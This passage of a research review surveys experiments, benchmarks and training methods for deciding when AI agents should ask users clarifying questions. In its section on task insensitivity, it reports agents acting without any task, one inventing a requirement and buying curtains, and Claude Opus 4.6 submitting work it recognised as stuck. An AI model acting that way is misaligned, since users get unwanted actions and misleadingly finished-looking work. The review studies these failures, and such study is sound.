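| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% | 47% | 56% | 55% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 47% | 44% | 41% | 42% |

The figures are success rates, and the percentages along the top show when the update arrived, as a share of the length of a run without it. Opus did best with late updates and Sonnet with early ones, but for both models even the latest update was far better than none. Late updates may work well in web tasks because a correction often changes only one field. In one example, the agent learned the starting point while comparing walking and driving times. It only had to change the address and recalculate the routes, although one agent left the old address in place and gave the wrong answer.

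Zou and colleagues also report that smaller models do worse with late updates. This finding is less reliable because the published rows for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 are identical at 40, 60 and 80%, which suggests a copying error.

Both experiments give the answer at a set percentage of a run, and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DynaRev*, show a weakness in this method. They gave web agents new requirements at a defined stage instead, such as after the first search results appeared. Agents reached that stage 57% of the way through a run on average, but the earliest and latest agents on the same task typically reached it 36 percentage points apart. An answer given at 30% may therefore reach one agent before an important choice and another after it, which would make any sharp deadline look gradual in the results.

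Zhang and colleagues also used 30 tasks to compare giving agents all the requirements at the start with adding some along the way. Adding them later improved the result in 32% of cases, worsened it in 28% and made no difference in the other 40%. These agents began with a sensible, workable request, so the later requirements didn't necessarily contradict a guess the agent had made.

The strongest evidence for asking early comes from larger projects and newer models. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 programming tasks built from real freelance jobs worth at least $4,000 each. Agents either asked a simulated client all their questions before writing any code, or could ask questions while coding.

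| Model | No questions | Questions mixed with coding | Questions before coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 26% | 49% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 13% | 39% |

The figures are the share of projects that passed every test. With Luna, 30 projects passed only when the agent asked its questions first, and 7 passed only when it could mix questions with coding. With GLM, the counts were 29 and 3. Chance is an unlikely explanation for these differences. Agents that mixed questions with coding also answered fewer questions about the client's requirements correctly afterwards. Li and colleagues suggest that these agents confused old assumptions with the client's latest answers.

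This experiment compares two ways of working rather than delivering the same answer at two times, so agents that could ask later may simply have asked different questions. The result still supports a separate period for questions before building, but not the idea that asking during the work is worse than not asking.

### Looking before asking

Asking which features matter is most like asking for goal information. If the laptop matters, the coffee arm should choose a different path from the first movement, just as an agent that knows the user wants CSV writes different code from the start. Asking about permitted values, such as how close the hand may come, is more like asking for a constraint. The analogy suggests asking whether a feature matters before choosing an approach that depends on the answer, but none of these experiments tested feature queries for learning a reward.

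An agent sometimes has to look around before it can ask. It can't ask which of two customer tables to use until it has seen that there are two, and the arm can't ask about a stack of papers before its camera has found them. A brief look first seems to do little harm. On MCP-Atlas, the message at 10% came after one action, or two in the longest tasks, and answers about the goal still helped almost as much at that point as a complete instruction. In Li and colleagues' more successful condition, agents also inspected the client's files before and between their questions, but they couldn't start building until they had finished asking.

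The agent with the quarterly report could therefore open the files first. If it finds both fiscal and calendar dates, it should ask which to use before building a table. It should keep considering both interpretations while it looks, since Shen and colleagues found that coding agents often went wrong while they were still reading.

Slow replies are another reason to ask early. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can search for a missing detail, ask a busy person, or carry on with work that doesn't depend on it. They show that an agent with more independent work can do better by asking sooner. Suppose a reply takes four minutes and the agent has six minutes of such work. If it asks first, it has both the answer and the finished work after six minutes, but if it works first, it needs ten. An agent with no other work may do better to search before interrupting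 anyone. The forced-answer experiment couldn't show this effect because its answers arrived instantly.

Some questions will still come late. In the real client conversations behind the freelance tasks, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request emerged in the first quarter of the conversation. Zhang and colleagues tested several ways for one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, to handle a late answer. When it continued with the new message added, it satisfied 65% of the requirements on average. Starting again in a fresh browser lowered this to 59%. Rewriting the old and new instructions as one up-to-date request, while keeping the work already done, raised it to 72%.

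## Benchmarks and usage records of whether language agents ask

In most of the last section's experiments, the researchers decided when the agent got its answer, whereas in a benchmark the agent decides whether and when to ask. A benchmark gives many models the same incomplete requests and a way to ask about them, then records which models ask and what they ask about. Another language model usually plays the user, and it can give wrong answers.

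### How a benchmark removes a requirement

Suppose the complete task is to produce a quarterly report by fiscal quarter, in thousands of dollars, as a spreadsheet. To turn it into a test of asking, the researchers:

1. delete one or more requirements, such as the fiscal quarters;
2. check that agents fail without the deleted detail and succeed with it;
3. give the complete task to a simulated user, and give the agent a tool for asking that user questions;
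4. score both the finished work and the questions.

The second step matters because some gaps are harmless. For example, if the company's files contain only fiscal quarters, an agent will use them without being told. Before the trial runs mentioned in the last section, Pu and colleagues have a language model rate how much the task depends on each detail and how easily an agent could guess it. They deliberately keep harmless gaps in 70 of their 285 incomplete tasks, since an agent doesn't need to ask about them.

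*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), sets a stricter test. People wrote three to five gaps into each of its 300 programming and database tasks. The gaps include missing values, ambiguous wording and contradictory instructions. A task stays in the benchmark only if agents that can't ask pass it at most 5% of the time and at least one model comes close to 90% when it has all the answers.

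Many of these gaps are invisible until the agent starts work. For example, a database request might mention "quick pit stops" when nothing in the database defines "quick". Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% from the written request alone. This supports exploring briefly before asking.

### What the scores measure

| Measure | What it records | What it leaves out |
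|---|---|---|
| Ask rate | Share of runs with at least one question | Whether the question was any use |
| Accuracy of the decision to ask | Share of requests where the agent asked if something was missing and didn't if nothing was | What the agent asked |
| Question precision | Share of questions that concern a missing requirement | Requirements the agent never asked about |
| Task recovery | Whether the agent identified the task the user wanted | How much effort that took |
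| Turns used | Length of the conversation | What the conversation achieved |

Suppose half of 100 requests are incomplete, and an agent asks a question on 40 of those and 20 of the complete ones. Its ask rate is 60%, and its decisions are 70% accurate because it rightly asked 40 times and rightly stayed quiet 30 times. An agent that always asks would be 50% accurate. But if every request is incomplete, as in HiL-Bench, always asking is 100% accurate, so the benchmark needs some other way to discourage needless questions.

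Trinh and colleagues do this by combining precision with recall, the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolve:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the paper's example, a task has five gaps, and an agent must resolve all of them to pass. An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of the gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. The formula discourages asking large numbers of questions, but it can also favor an agent that is bound to fail because it leaves a gap unresolved.

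| Questions asked | Gaps resolved | Ask-F1 | Can the agent pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33% | No |
| 50 | 4 | 14.5% | No |
| 50 | 5 | 18% | Yes |
| 6 | 5 | 91% | Yes |

On Ask-F1, the agent that asks one good question and then builds the wrong thing scores higher than the one that asks 50 and gets everything it needs. Fifty questions would exhaust most users, but whether they are worse than a failed project depends on how long each answer takes and how much the project is worth, and Ask-F1 includes neither of these.

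Pu and colleagues instead divide the improvement in results by the number of questions. They also vary what the agent believes about the user's time. The table shows results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 over 300 runs of tasks with software tools. The gain is the rise in its average partial score when it could ask questions.

| What the prompt said about the user | Questions | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
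| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Waiting to answer, so do not guess | 266 | 25.6 points |

The first 124 questions added about 0.13 points each. Going from 124 to 186 added about 0.11 points per extra question, and going from 186 to 266 added only 0.03. An agent deciding whether to ask another question needs to know how much that question would add, which the average gain per question doesn't show. Pu and colleagues leave quantifying the value of the user's time to future work.

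Other benchmarks test narrower skills. As Pu and colleagues describe them, QuestBench gives a model reasoning problems with exactly one missing variable, and UserBench simulates users who reveal their preferences gradually. Because each QuestBench problem has only one gap, the benchmark can test which question a model picks but not whether it stops asking at the right time. Trinh and colleagues say that no earlier benchmark penalized excessive questions in its score. Ambig-SWE covers unclear software requests, but it belongs to a group of benchmarks that mostly score the finished work, so a failure may come from misreading the request or from bad code.

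### How many gaps agents find

When given all the information, the four models in HiL-Bench passed 86 to 91% of the database tasks and 67 to 85% of the programming tasks, where a pass means that at least one of three attempts succeeded. They did far worse when they had to ask for what was missing.

| Model | Database: passed | Gaps resolved | Questions on target | Programming: passed | Gaps resolved | Questions on target |
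|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5% | 14% | 55% | 2% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17% | 23% | 54% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35% | 59% | 36% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 61% | 54% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

The pass rates understate how well the models asked, because missing one gap out of four is enough to fail. If Claude had an independent 61% chance of resolving each gap, it would resolve every gap in an average database task about 16% of the time, and would do so at least once in three attempts about 40% of the time. Its actual pass rate was 39%, so the fall from 91% is what one would expect from an agent that finds most gaps but rarely all of them.

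On the programming tasks, Claude passed the most but had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models, because three quarters of its questions did not uncover missing information. Claude is the better choice here for a user with time to answer its questions, but may not be for a very busy one. Newer models have since replaced all four.

Ask rates are even harder to compare across benchmarks. In Pu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of runs with software tools but in only 11% of code repairs. On the code repairs, it passed 79% of the incomplete tasks and gained nothing from being able to ask. It asked in 79% of runs on office tasks in a simulated company, and GPT-5.2 asked in 87%. In the 300 sessions that Gulati and colleagues ran with tasks from the same company, the two models' rates were 23% and 52%, respectively. An ask rate therefore describes a model only with a particular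 prompt and set of tasks.

### Recovering the task the user meant

In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) separate understanding a request from carrying it out. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard model of acting when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the task the user wants and how much of it they have worked out so far. The agent sees only the conversation. At each turn it can send another message or commit to a task. Committing ends the test, so the agent never has to carry out the task.

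The user starts out vague. Someone who wants a toy excavator for a small child may say only, "I need something to keep him busy." After every turn, the researchers have the model rank 15 candidate tasks in a separate conversation, so that it can't use the list to choose its questions. For shopping, the candidates are the right product and 14 others from an Amazon search. For office work and programming, a language model writes 14 variations on the real task. A random guess is right 6.7% of the time.

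On average, the 14 models ranked the right task first in 22% of shopping conversations, 28% of office work conversations and 32% of programming conversations. The models were about equally good at shopping when given a complete request, but their success ranged from 8% to 54% when the request was vague, so finding out what the task is is evidently a different skill from doing it well.

The number of turns a model took before committing hardly depended on the kind of task. GPT-5.4 committed after 1.2 to 2.4 turns on average in all three domains, the Gemini and Claude models after 3.7 to 5.9, and the small Qwen3.5-9B after 6.4 to 8.5. The rank correlation between any two domains was at least 0.92. Each model's timing looks more like a general tendency than a response to the particular request. That is a problem if, as Gulati and colleagues concluded, the best time for a question depends mainly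 on the task. However, the researchers ran the models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and the models might wait longer before committing with more reasoning.

More conversation didn't guarantee a better result. In shopping, Qwen3.5-9B found the right product 16% of the time, barely more than GPT-5.4's 13%.

Dai and colleagues are unusual in putting an explicit price on each turn:

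score = 1.5 × rank − 0.02 × turns

The rank runs from 0, when the right task is last, to 1, when it is first. Moving the right task up one place is therefore worth about five turns. But a shopper receives only one product, so an agent can earn its score by ranking the right product third and still buy the wrong one. In shopping, GPT-5.4 scored higher than Qwen3.5-27B (0.71 to 0.68), although Qwen put the right product first 32% of the time, more than twice as often as GPT-5.4.

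### Whether people ask better questions

Dai and colleagues also had 50 people take the agent's place. The people identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model, GLM-5.1, and about 25% for the typical model under the same conditions. These scores aren't comparable with the models' 22 to 32% given earlier, because this test used only shopping tasks, with five products, and the simulated user began with a much clearer request.

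People clearly did better than the typical model, but their 11-point lead over GLM-5.1 is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 9 points, so it could be chance. People did best on three of the five products, while some models beat them on the dog treats and the toiletry bag.

On the combined score, people came last with 0.64, while the lowest-scoring model got 0.70. Even if everyone had used all 15 turns, a score of 0.64 would put the right product in about sixth place on average. Perhaps people chose their favorite carefully and then didn't bother to order the other 14.

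One test gave the models transcripts of conversations in which people had asked the questions. With these, the typical model identified the right product 49.5% of the time, about twice as often as with its own conversations. This suggests that the models were weaker at asking questions than at drawing conclusions from the answers, at least for these five products.

### Questions about what the user already said

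*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as agents that use a web browser. A language model plays 44 users, such as a retired traveler or a busy manager. It receives the complete task and a user's profile, then rewrites the request as that person might put it. The rewritten request leaves out some requirements, and the simulated user may add new ones. The agent can ask up to five questions.

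Of the 74 tasks, 38 require the agent to find information and 36 require it to do something, such as book a room or send an email. The researchers ran each task with four of the users and once with the original instruction, which omits nothing. The table shows the share of runs in which the model asked a question, for six of the nine models.

| Model | Information: rewritten | Information: original | Action: rewritten | Action: original |
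|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 21.1% | 53.5% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 7.9% | 49.3% | 27.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 5.3% | 40.3% | 25.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6% | 2.6% | 22.9% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% |

Most omissions were in the information tasks, yet only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked in more than 5% of these runs. GPT-6 Astra also asked almost as often when the instruction was complete, so its higher ask rate is not evidence that it noticed what was missing.

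The nine models asked 609 questions in all. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted, while 53% were about one the user had already stated and 23% were about neither. Some of the 53% were appropriate. Agents asked in 78% of the action runs in which the user wanted to review something first, mostly to get confirmation. An agent that has to ask before sending an offer is right to ask "Shall I send this offer?", but a score based only on missing requirements would count that question as needless.

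The benchmark's outcome score has the same problem. If a user asks to see a draft first and the agent stops at the draft, the automatic check records a failure because the agent didn't send the offer. This explains 11% of the runs that scored lower than the original request. In another 60%, the agent acted on something the user said and still got it wrong. In 17%, the agent lost points solely on requirements the user never mentioned. Better questions would probably prevent only a minority of these failures.

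Li and colleagues then required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. This didn't help on rewritten requests, where its average score went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference that could be chance. On action tasks with the original instruction, the score fell from 0.583 to 0.472. Five tasks that had passed now failed because the simulated user answered the unnecessary question by inventing a constraint, and the agent obeyed it.

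### Acting without any task at all

An agent might fail to ask because it doesn't notice that something is missing. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the gap obvious in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* by replacing the entire task description with "xxxx". They take 400 points partway through household, science and shopping tasks in simulated environments, keep the record of earlier actions, and let the model either act or ask a question. Each model responds ten times at each point.

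GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 81% of its responses in the household tasks, 37% in science and 95% in shopping. The other four models acted in most of their responses in each environment, except that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted in only 42% of its science responses. The lower figures in science are weak evidence of willingness to ask a person, because that environment has a command for requesting the task, and the researchers counted using it as asking. By their totals, the command accounts for over 90% of the asking in science.

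Models were more likely to act when the next step seemed obvious, though that step could still be wrong for the user. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when its recent actions pointed to a particular next move, such as opening a cabinet it had just reached while carrying an object. When it still had to choose an object or a place, it acted in 29%.

Some models went ahead even after noting that they had no task. In one shopping example, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that nobody had stated a goal, reasoned that its own earlier click on "grey" must have been a requirement, and bought grey curtains. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged the missing task in 920 of its 960 shopping actions, and a language model judged that all 920 depended on the missing details. Trinh and colleagues similarly found that in 45% of the Claude Opus 4.6 failures they classed as alignment problems, the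 model recognized in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

The experiment shows that an agent can notice a gap without asking about it. But a user who types "xxxx" is an extreme case, the experiment tests single steps rather than whole tasks, and some of the actions were harmless ways of gathering information. It also doesn't show how often an agent would overlook one missing rule in an otherwise clear request.

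### When the simulated user gets it wrong

All the benchmarks that let agents converse depend on a program to answer in the user's place. The programs follow quite different rules.

| Benchmark | How the simulated user answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trinh and colleagues | Gives a stored answer if the question matches a known gap, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question" | Rejects sensible questions that nobody anticipated |
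| Pu and colleagues | Answers about the deleted details and otherwise tells the agent to use its judgment | Has no preferences beyond the original task |
| Dai and colleagues | Reveals more of the goal as the conversation goes on | The scores depend on how quickly it does so |
| Li and colleagues | Answers in character, using the profile and the original task | Invents details |

In PersonaCUABench, 78% of the simulated user's answers added details that were not in the task, and 9% contradicted it. Some of these additions are intentional, because the instructions tell the model playing the user to answer as that person plausibly would when the task doesn't settle the question. Real people also want things that no benchmark has listed. But when the benchmark scores the agent against the original task, following the user's answer can count as a mistake.

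In one case, an agent sensibly asked which year a request referred to. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four runs failed. With the original instruction, the agent didn't ask and passed. Runs in which the simulated user gave a contradictory answer averaged 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the other runs in which the agent asked a question. The benchmark therefore probably underestimates how much a correct answer would help.

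The count of questions about omitted requirements is uncertain too, because it depends on a judgment about what the user had already said. Two people checked the language model's labels of which requirements the user had mentioned. One agreed with the model on 85% of requirements and the other on 88%. But the model had labeled 83% of requirements as mentioned, so much of that agreement would occur by chance. After correcting for chance, agreement was 0.20 for one person and 0.47 for the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

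Dai and colleagues checked their simulated user against real people, 25 for each of three models. Each person named a product they had bought before, and the researchers built a simulated user for the same product. The models identified the right product 41% of the time with people and 42% with the simulation. Although these averages are close, GPT-5.4 had a combined score of 1.15 with people and 0.98 with the simulation, a gap of more than twice its standard error.

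The check also used easier cases than the main test. People who have already bought a product know what they want, so their conversations can't validate a simulated user who starts with only a vague wish. The conversations were also much longer, with GPT-5.4 averaging 10 to 12 turns, whereas it committed within about two in the main test. When the researchers stopped the simulated user's goal from developing gradually, GPT-5.4's score rose from about 1.0 to 1.2. The 22 to 32% figure therefore depends partly on how they programmed the user, and is more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often an agent will understand a real customer.

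Simulated users may also say too much. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Xuhui Zhou and co-authors that replaced the simulated customers in another benchmark with 451 people. The simulated customers were wordier, more polite and more complete in their first message, so an agent tested on such users has less need to ask questions than it would with real people.

### Records of real use

Records from deployed agents show how they behave with real users rather than simulated ones. The best-known example is Anthropic's 2026 study of how much autonomy people give to agents, including its coding agent, Claude Code. According to a summary posted by CFA UK, a professional body for investment managers, on the most complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Darwin AI's summary, *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, instead reports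 that Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on simple ones.

Darwin AI also lists the most common reasons on each side.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information | 21% | It seemed slow or stuck | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |

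Only the 13% are clearly clarification questions in the sense used here, though a choice of approaches can also depend on an unstated requirement. The 32% are probably the best evidence of questions that Claude Code should have asked, since the person had to step in to supply something it lacked. But some of those people may have volunteered a detail that Claude Code would soon have asked for or found by itself.

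New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%, according to CFA UK's summary. The interruption rate also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*. This rise is not a sign that the agent got worse, because someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt. Within Anthropic, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions could mean that Claude Code needed less help, that people trusted it more, or that they gave it different work.

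None of these figures shows whether a question was needed. That depends on what the agent would have done without an answer and whether the user would have minded, and logs record only what happened. If the agent guesses wrong and the user fixes the result the next day without saying so, the session looks like a success that needed no questions, while a question about something the agent could have looked up looks like careful clarification. Asking more on complex tasks could reflect good judgment or just more frequent confusion.

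More data of the same kind won't solve this. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people, but it doesn't record what the agent would have guessed if it hadn't asked. A company could have the agent write down its best guess before each question, then check how often the user's answer differs. If the guess is nearly always right, the agent may be asking too much, unless a rare mistake would be as serious as in the earlier example of the stack of papers.

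## Experiments in training agents to ask at the right time

Benchmarks can show that a model asks too little, but not why. One likely cause is preference training, in which people compare replies to the same message and the model learns to write the kind they prefer. Because the raters judge only a single turn of the conversation, a reply that delivers a quarterly report can look better than a question, which has delivered nothing yet, even if the model guessed which quarters the user meant.

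*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests this explanation. As a remedy, it proposes that raters state a preference only after they have answered the model's question and seen what it does with the answer. Suppose ten people ask for the report, and six want calendar quarters while four want fiscal ones. Guessing calendar quarters satisfies six of them. If the model asks first and then gets nine reports right, asking wins. In a tie, the direct answer wins because it saves everyone a turn.

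### Scoring a question by the conversation that follows

Zhang and colleagues tested this on factual questions, with simulated users in place of raters. The model wrote six possible clarifying questions for each factual question. Simulated users, one for each accepted answer, replied to them, and training favored the clarifying questions that most often led the model to the answer the user wanted. In a second version, training also compared these six options with answering directly, so the model could also learn when not to ask. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which measure how closely the model's answers matched those the users wanted.

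| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 21.4 | 24.7 | 21.4 |
| Always ask, questions judged on their own | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always ask, questions judged by the final answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Choose whether to ask | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Judging clarifying questions by the final answer added 4 to 6 points. But some of the benefit of asking may come from the simulated user. Asking raised Llama 2's score from 25.0 to 38.3 even on questions with only one accepted answer, and the program playing the user had access to that answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained it, but hints could remain, and someone who asks a factual question usually can't give hints.

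Choosing when to ask was much harder. The Llama 2 version asked 56% of the time and scored 24.3, while asking equally often at random scored 23.4. Its choices matched 54% of the time with people's judgments of which questions were ambiguous, compared with 52% for random choices.

An earlier method, *STaR-GATE* (2024), trained a model on a selection of its own questions. The model questioned simulated people with different personas, and the method kept the questions whose answers made the model more likely to give the person a suitable reply. Zhang and colleagues tried scoring questions in a similar way and found it less effective than checking whether the final answer was right (27.2 against 32.8 with Llama 2).

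Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations about writing, programming and mathematics. They simulate the next few turns after each possible reply and average the reward of the resulting conversations:

reward = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + rating for interactivity

Length is the amount of text in the conversation, λ sets how heavily it is penalized, and a language model gives the rating, from 0 to 1. In one example, a user wants code that splits a text file into words. In one reply, the model guesses that the user also wants to remove common words, and in another, it asks. The guess got the higher score on a conventional measure of helpfulness. When the researchers simulated two or three further turns, the question scored much higher, because the user's answer led to working code.

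With this training, Llama-3.1-8B passed 13.0% of the programming tasks, compared with 9.3% before training and 11.0% when prompted to ask questions. Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write documents with one of the three versions. People who used the trained model spent 10.4% less time than those with the original and 15.6% less than those with the prompted version, which often asked needless questions. This is rare evidence from real users, but everyone had to take at least eight turns, so we can't tell whether someone in a hurry would have finished sooner with fewer questions.

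In all these methods, the reward comes from what happens after the question, which makes it hard to tell which of several questions helped. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) points out that a single reward at the end of a conversation gives no credit to particular questions, and that simulating more conversations doesn't remove this problem. If an agent asks five questions and succeeds, the reward is the same whether all five mattered or only one.

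### Charging for every turn

The simplest way to discourage needless questions is to subtract a penalty for each turn, as Dai and colleagues do in their score, 1.5 × rank − 0.02 × turns. Moving the right candidate up one place offsets the penalty for about five turns, so another question is worthwhile if it is expected to gain more than about 0.19 places. A one in five chance of gaining a single place is enough. Moving from sixth place to first offsets 27 turns, more than the limit of 15, so the penalty does little to restrain an agent that is still unsure.

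Dai and colleagues used this score to evaluate two ways of training Qwen3.5-9B on shopping conversations. In supervised training, the model imitated 500 conversations, each the best of five attempts. In reinforcement learning, it held its own conversations and became more likely to repeat what earned a high reward. The reward depended on the final rank, with a penalty of 0.5 if the model reached the 15-turn limit without choosing a product. Unlike the score, the reward did not penalize each turn.

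| Result on about 300 vague requests | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right product first | 15.2% | 19.6% | 23.6% |
| Average turns | 8.9 | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| Score | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Confident and right | 11.0% | 9.0% | 16.9% |
| Confident and wrong | 53.0% | 30.9% | 18.8% |

Reinforcement learning clearly improved the share of right products, but the gain from supervised training is small enough to be chance. The scores are less impressive than they look, because they imply that the right product's average place rose from about 11th to 8th, and a random order would also put it 8th on average.

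When the model was confident, it was right 17% of the time before reinforcement learning and 47% of the time after. This change may matter more for timing, because an agent that stops asking once it feels sure needs its confidence to be reliable.

The researchers trained the model on fairly clear requests, and some of what it learned carried over to the vague ones used in testing. On the five products that people had also tried to identify, however, the two trained versions had success rates of 22.5% and 27.5%, about the same as the untrained model's 26.6% and well below the people's 48%. Training didn't penalize asking, so the experiment doesn't test whether a penalty for each turn teaches a model when to ask.

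### Rewarding information about the user's goal

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) reward each question separately in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*. They use customer-service tasks in which an agent looks up and changes orders, and they train a small second model, the clarifier, to decide whether to interrupt with a question.

reward = average log probability of the true goal after the answer − the same average before the question

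The goal is a written description of what the customer wants, and the average is over its tokens, the word pieces that a language model processes. Training works as follows:

1. After the agent uses a tool, the clarifier reads the conversation and either writes one question or declines to ask.
2. The program samples several such responses at the same point, and a simulated customer answers each question.
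3. The clarifier's own model estimates how probable the true goal is with and without each exchange.
4. The difference is the reward. Declining to ask earns zero.
5. The program compares each reward with the average for that point and makes the better responses more likely.

In one case, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers for gray ones and pay with a gift card. Before any question, the average log probability of the tokens in the customer's goal was −3.26. Asking the customer to confirm the gray sneakers lowered it to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. Asking how the customer wanted to pay raised it to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65, making each token about 1.9 times as probable on average.

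This reward can discourage some useless questions without a separate penalty, since they can score below zero. But it weights every token of the goal equally. A question that reveals a long gift card number can score higher than one that reveals the single word "leather", even if the agent could look up the number but would order the wrong material without asking.

Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier on 500 retail conversations and tested it on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

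| Clarifier | Retail success | Airline success | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a language model's ratings of its questions | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Trained on the probability after the answer only | 15.6% | 10.0% | 2.4 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

The drop in questions is clearer than the rise in success, which was about two tasks in each domain. Much of the failure came from the agent itself, which succeeded in only 20% of retail and 16% of airline tasks even when the customer stated everything at the start. Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3% with 1.2 questions per task.

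The fourth row is puzzling. The probability before the question is the same for every response at a given point, so subtracting it shouldn't change which responses beat the average. The result may depend on how the program scored declining to ask, or it may be noise.

### Estimating what a question adds

An answer can be informative without helping the agent. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, therefore estimate how much a question improves the result for the agent being trained:

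value of asking = expected result if the agent asks first − expected result if it carries on

An agent that carries on without asking this question may still ask questions of its own, so the difference measures what this question adds. The value also depends on whether the agent can use the answer. When an agent has to choose between two equally likely options, the question raises its chance of success from 50% to 100% if it follows the user's answer, but is worth nothing if it ignores the answer.

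The method trains the agent together with a small program, the controller, that predicts the value of each question:

1. At some point in a task, a fixed procedure lists up to six missing details, such as a date or a budget.
2. The program finishes the task five times from that point, with the same hidden goal. Usually the agent carries on in two runs, asks about a promising detail in two, and asks about another detail in one.
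3. It subtracts the average result of carrying on from the average result of each question. If carrying on scores 0.4 and 0.6 and asking about the budget scores 0.7 and 0.9, the question is worth 0.3.
4. The controller learns to predict these differences from the conversation.
5. The agent learns from the same runs, becoming more likely to repeat whatever beat carrying on. A correction stops the details that the program tries most often from dominating the training.
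6. The cycle repeats with the updated agent, because a question can lose value once the agent manages better without it, or gain value once it uses the answer well.

After training, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. Otherwise the agent carries on.

A single estimate is very noisy. If a task succeeds or fails with about even odds, an estimate from two runs of each kind has a standard error of 0.5, and a useful question will often look harmful. So the controller has to average over many similar situations.

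Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model. One benchmark, IN3, mixes vague and complete instructions. The trained agent asked before answering on 85.6% of the vague ones, and it correctly decided whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions, compared with 65.7% for the untrained model and 77.5% for supervised training, the best rival method. Since the agent's overall score is lower than its score on vague instructions, it must have asked needlessly on at least 16% of the complete ones.

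Larger untrained models were only slightly better at this decision. The 8-billion-parameter version was right 67.0% of the time and the 14-billion version 70.1%. Training mattered much more than size among these small models, though this may not hold for today's largest ones.

Noticing that information is missing is still easier than obtaining all of it. On another benchmark, the trained agent obtained every missing detail in 35% of tasks, up from 24% for the untrained model.

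The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. These are scores out of 100 for trip planning and airline customer service.

| Version | Trip planning | Airline service |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.7 | 23.8 |
| Full method | 63.7 | 35.0 |
| Controller removed after training | 59.5 | 28.9 |
| Controller not updated while the agent learned | 61.8 | 28.3 |
| Training questions chosen by information gain | 61.0 | 23.3 |
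| Training questions chosen without predicted values | 56.2 | 26.7 |

Most of the improvement in trip planning remained without the controller, so the agent itself had learned to ask and use the answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same list of questions and the same number of runs reached only 44.8 on the trip-planning tasks. The airline scores varied by 2 to 4 points between runs, so they support only rough comparisons. Choosing questions by information gain produced the lowest airline scores, possibly because informative questions used up turns the agent needed for the work.

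Huang and colleagues set the penalty for asking a question to zero unless the benchmark specifies one. With no penalty, the controller asks whenever it predicts any improvement, however small. When a request lacks information, the controller uses the template "Could you tell me: ...?" This is the value request from Cakmak and Thomaz's list, so the controller asks for a missing detail without first asking whether that detail matters.

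### Transfer to new tasks

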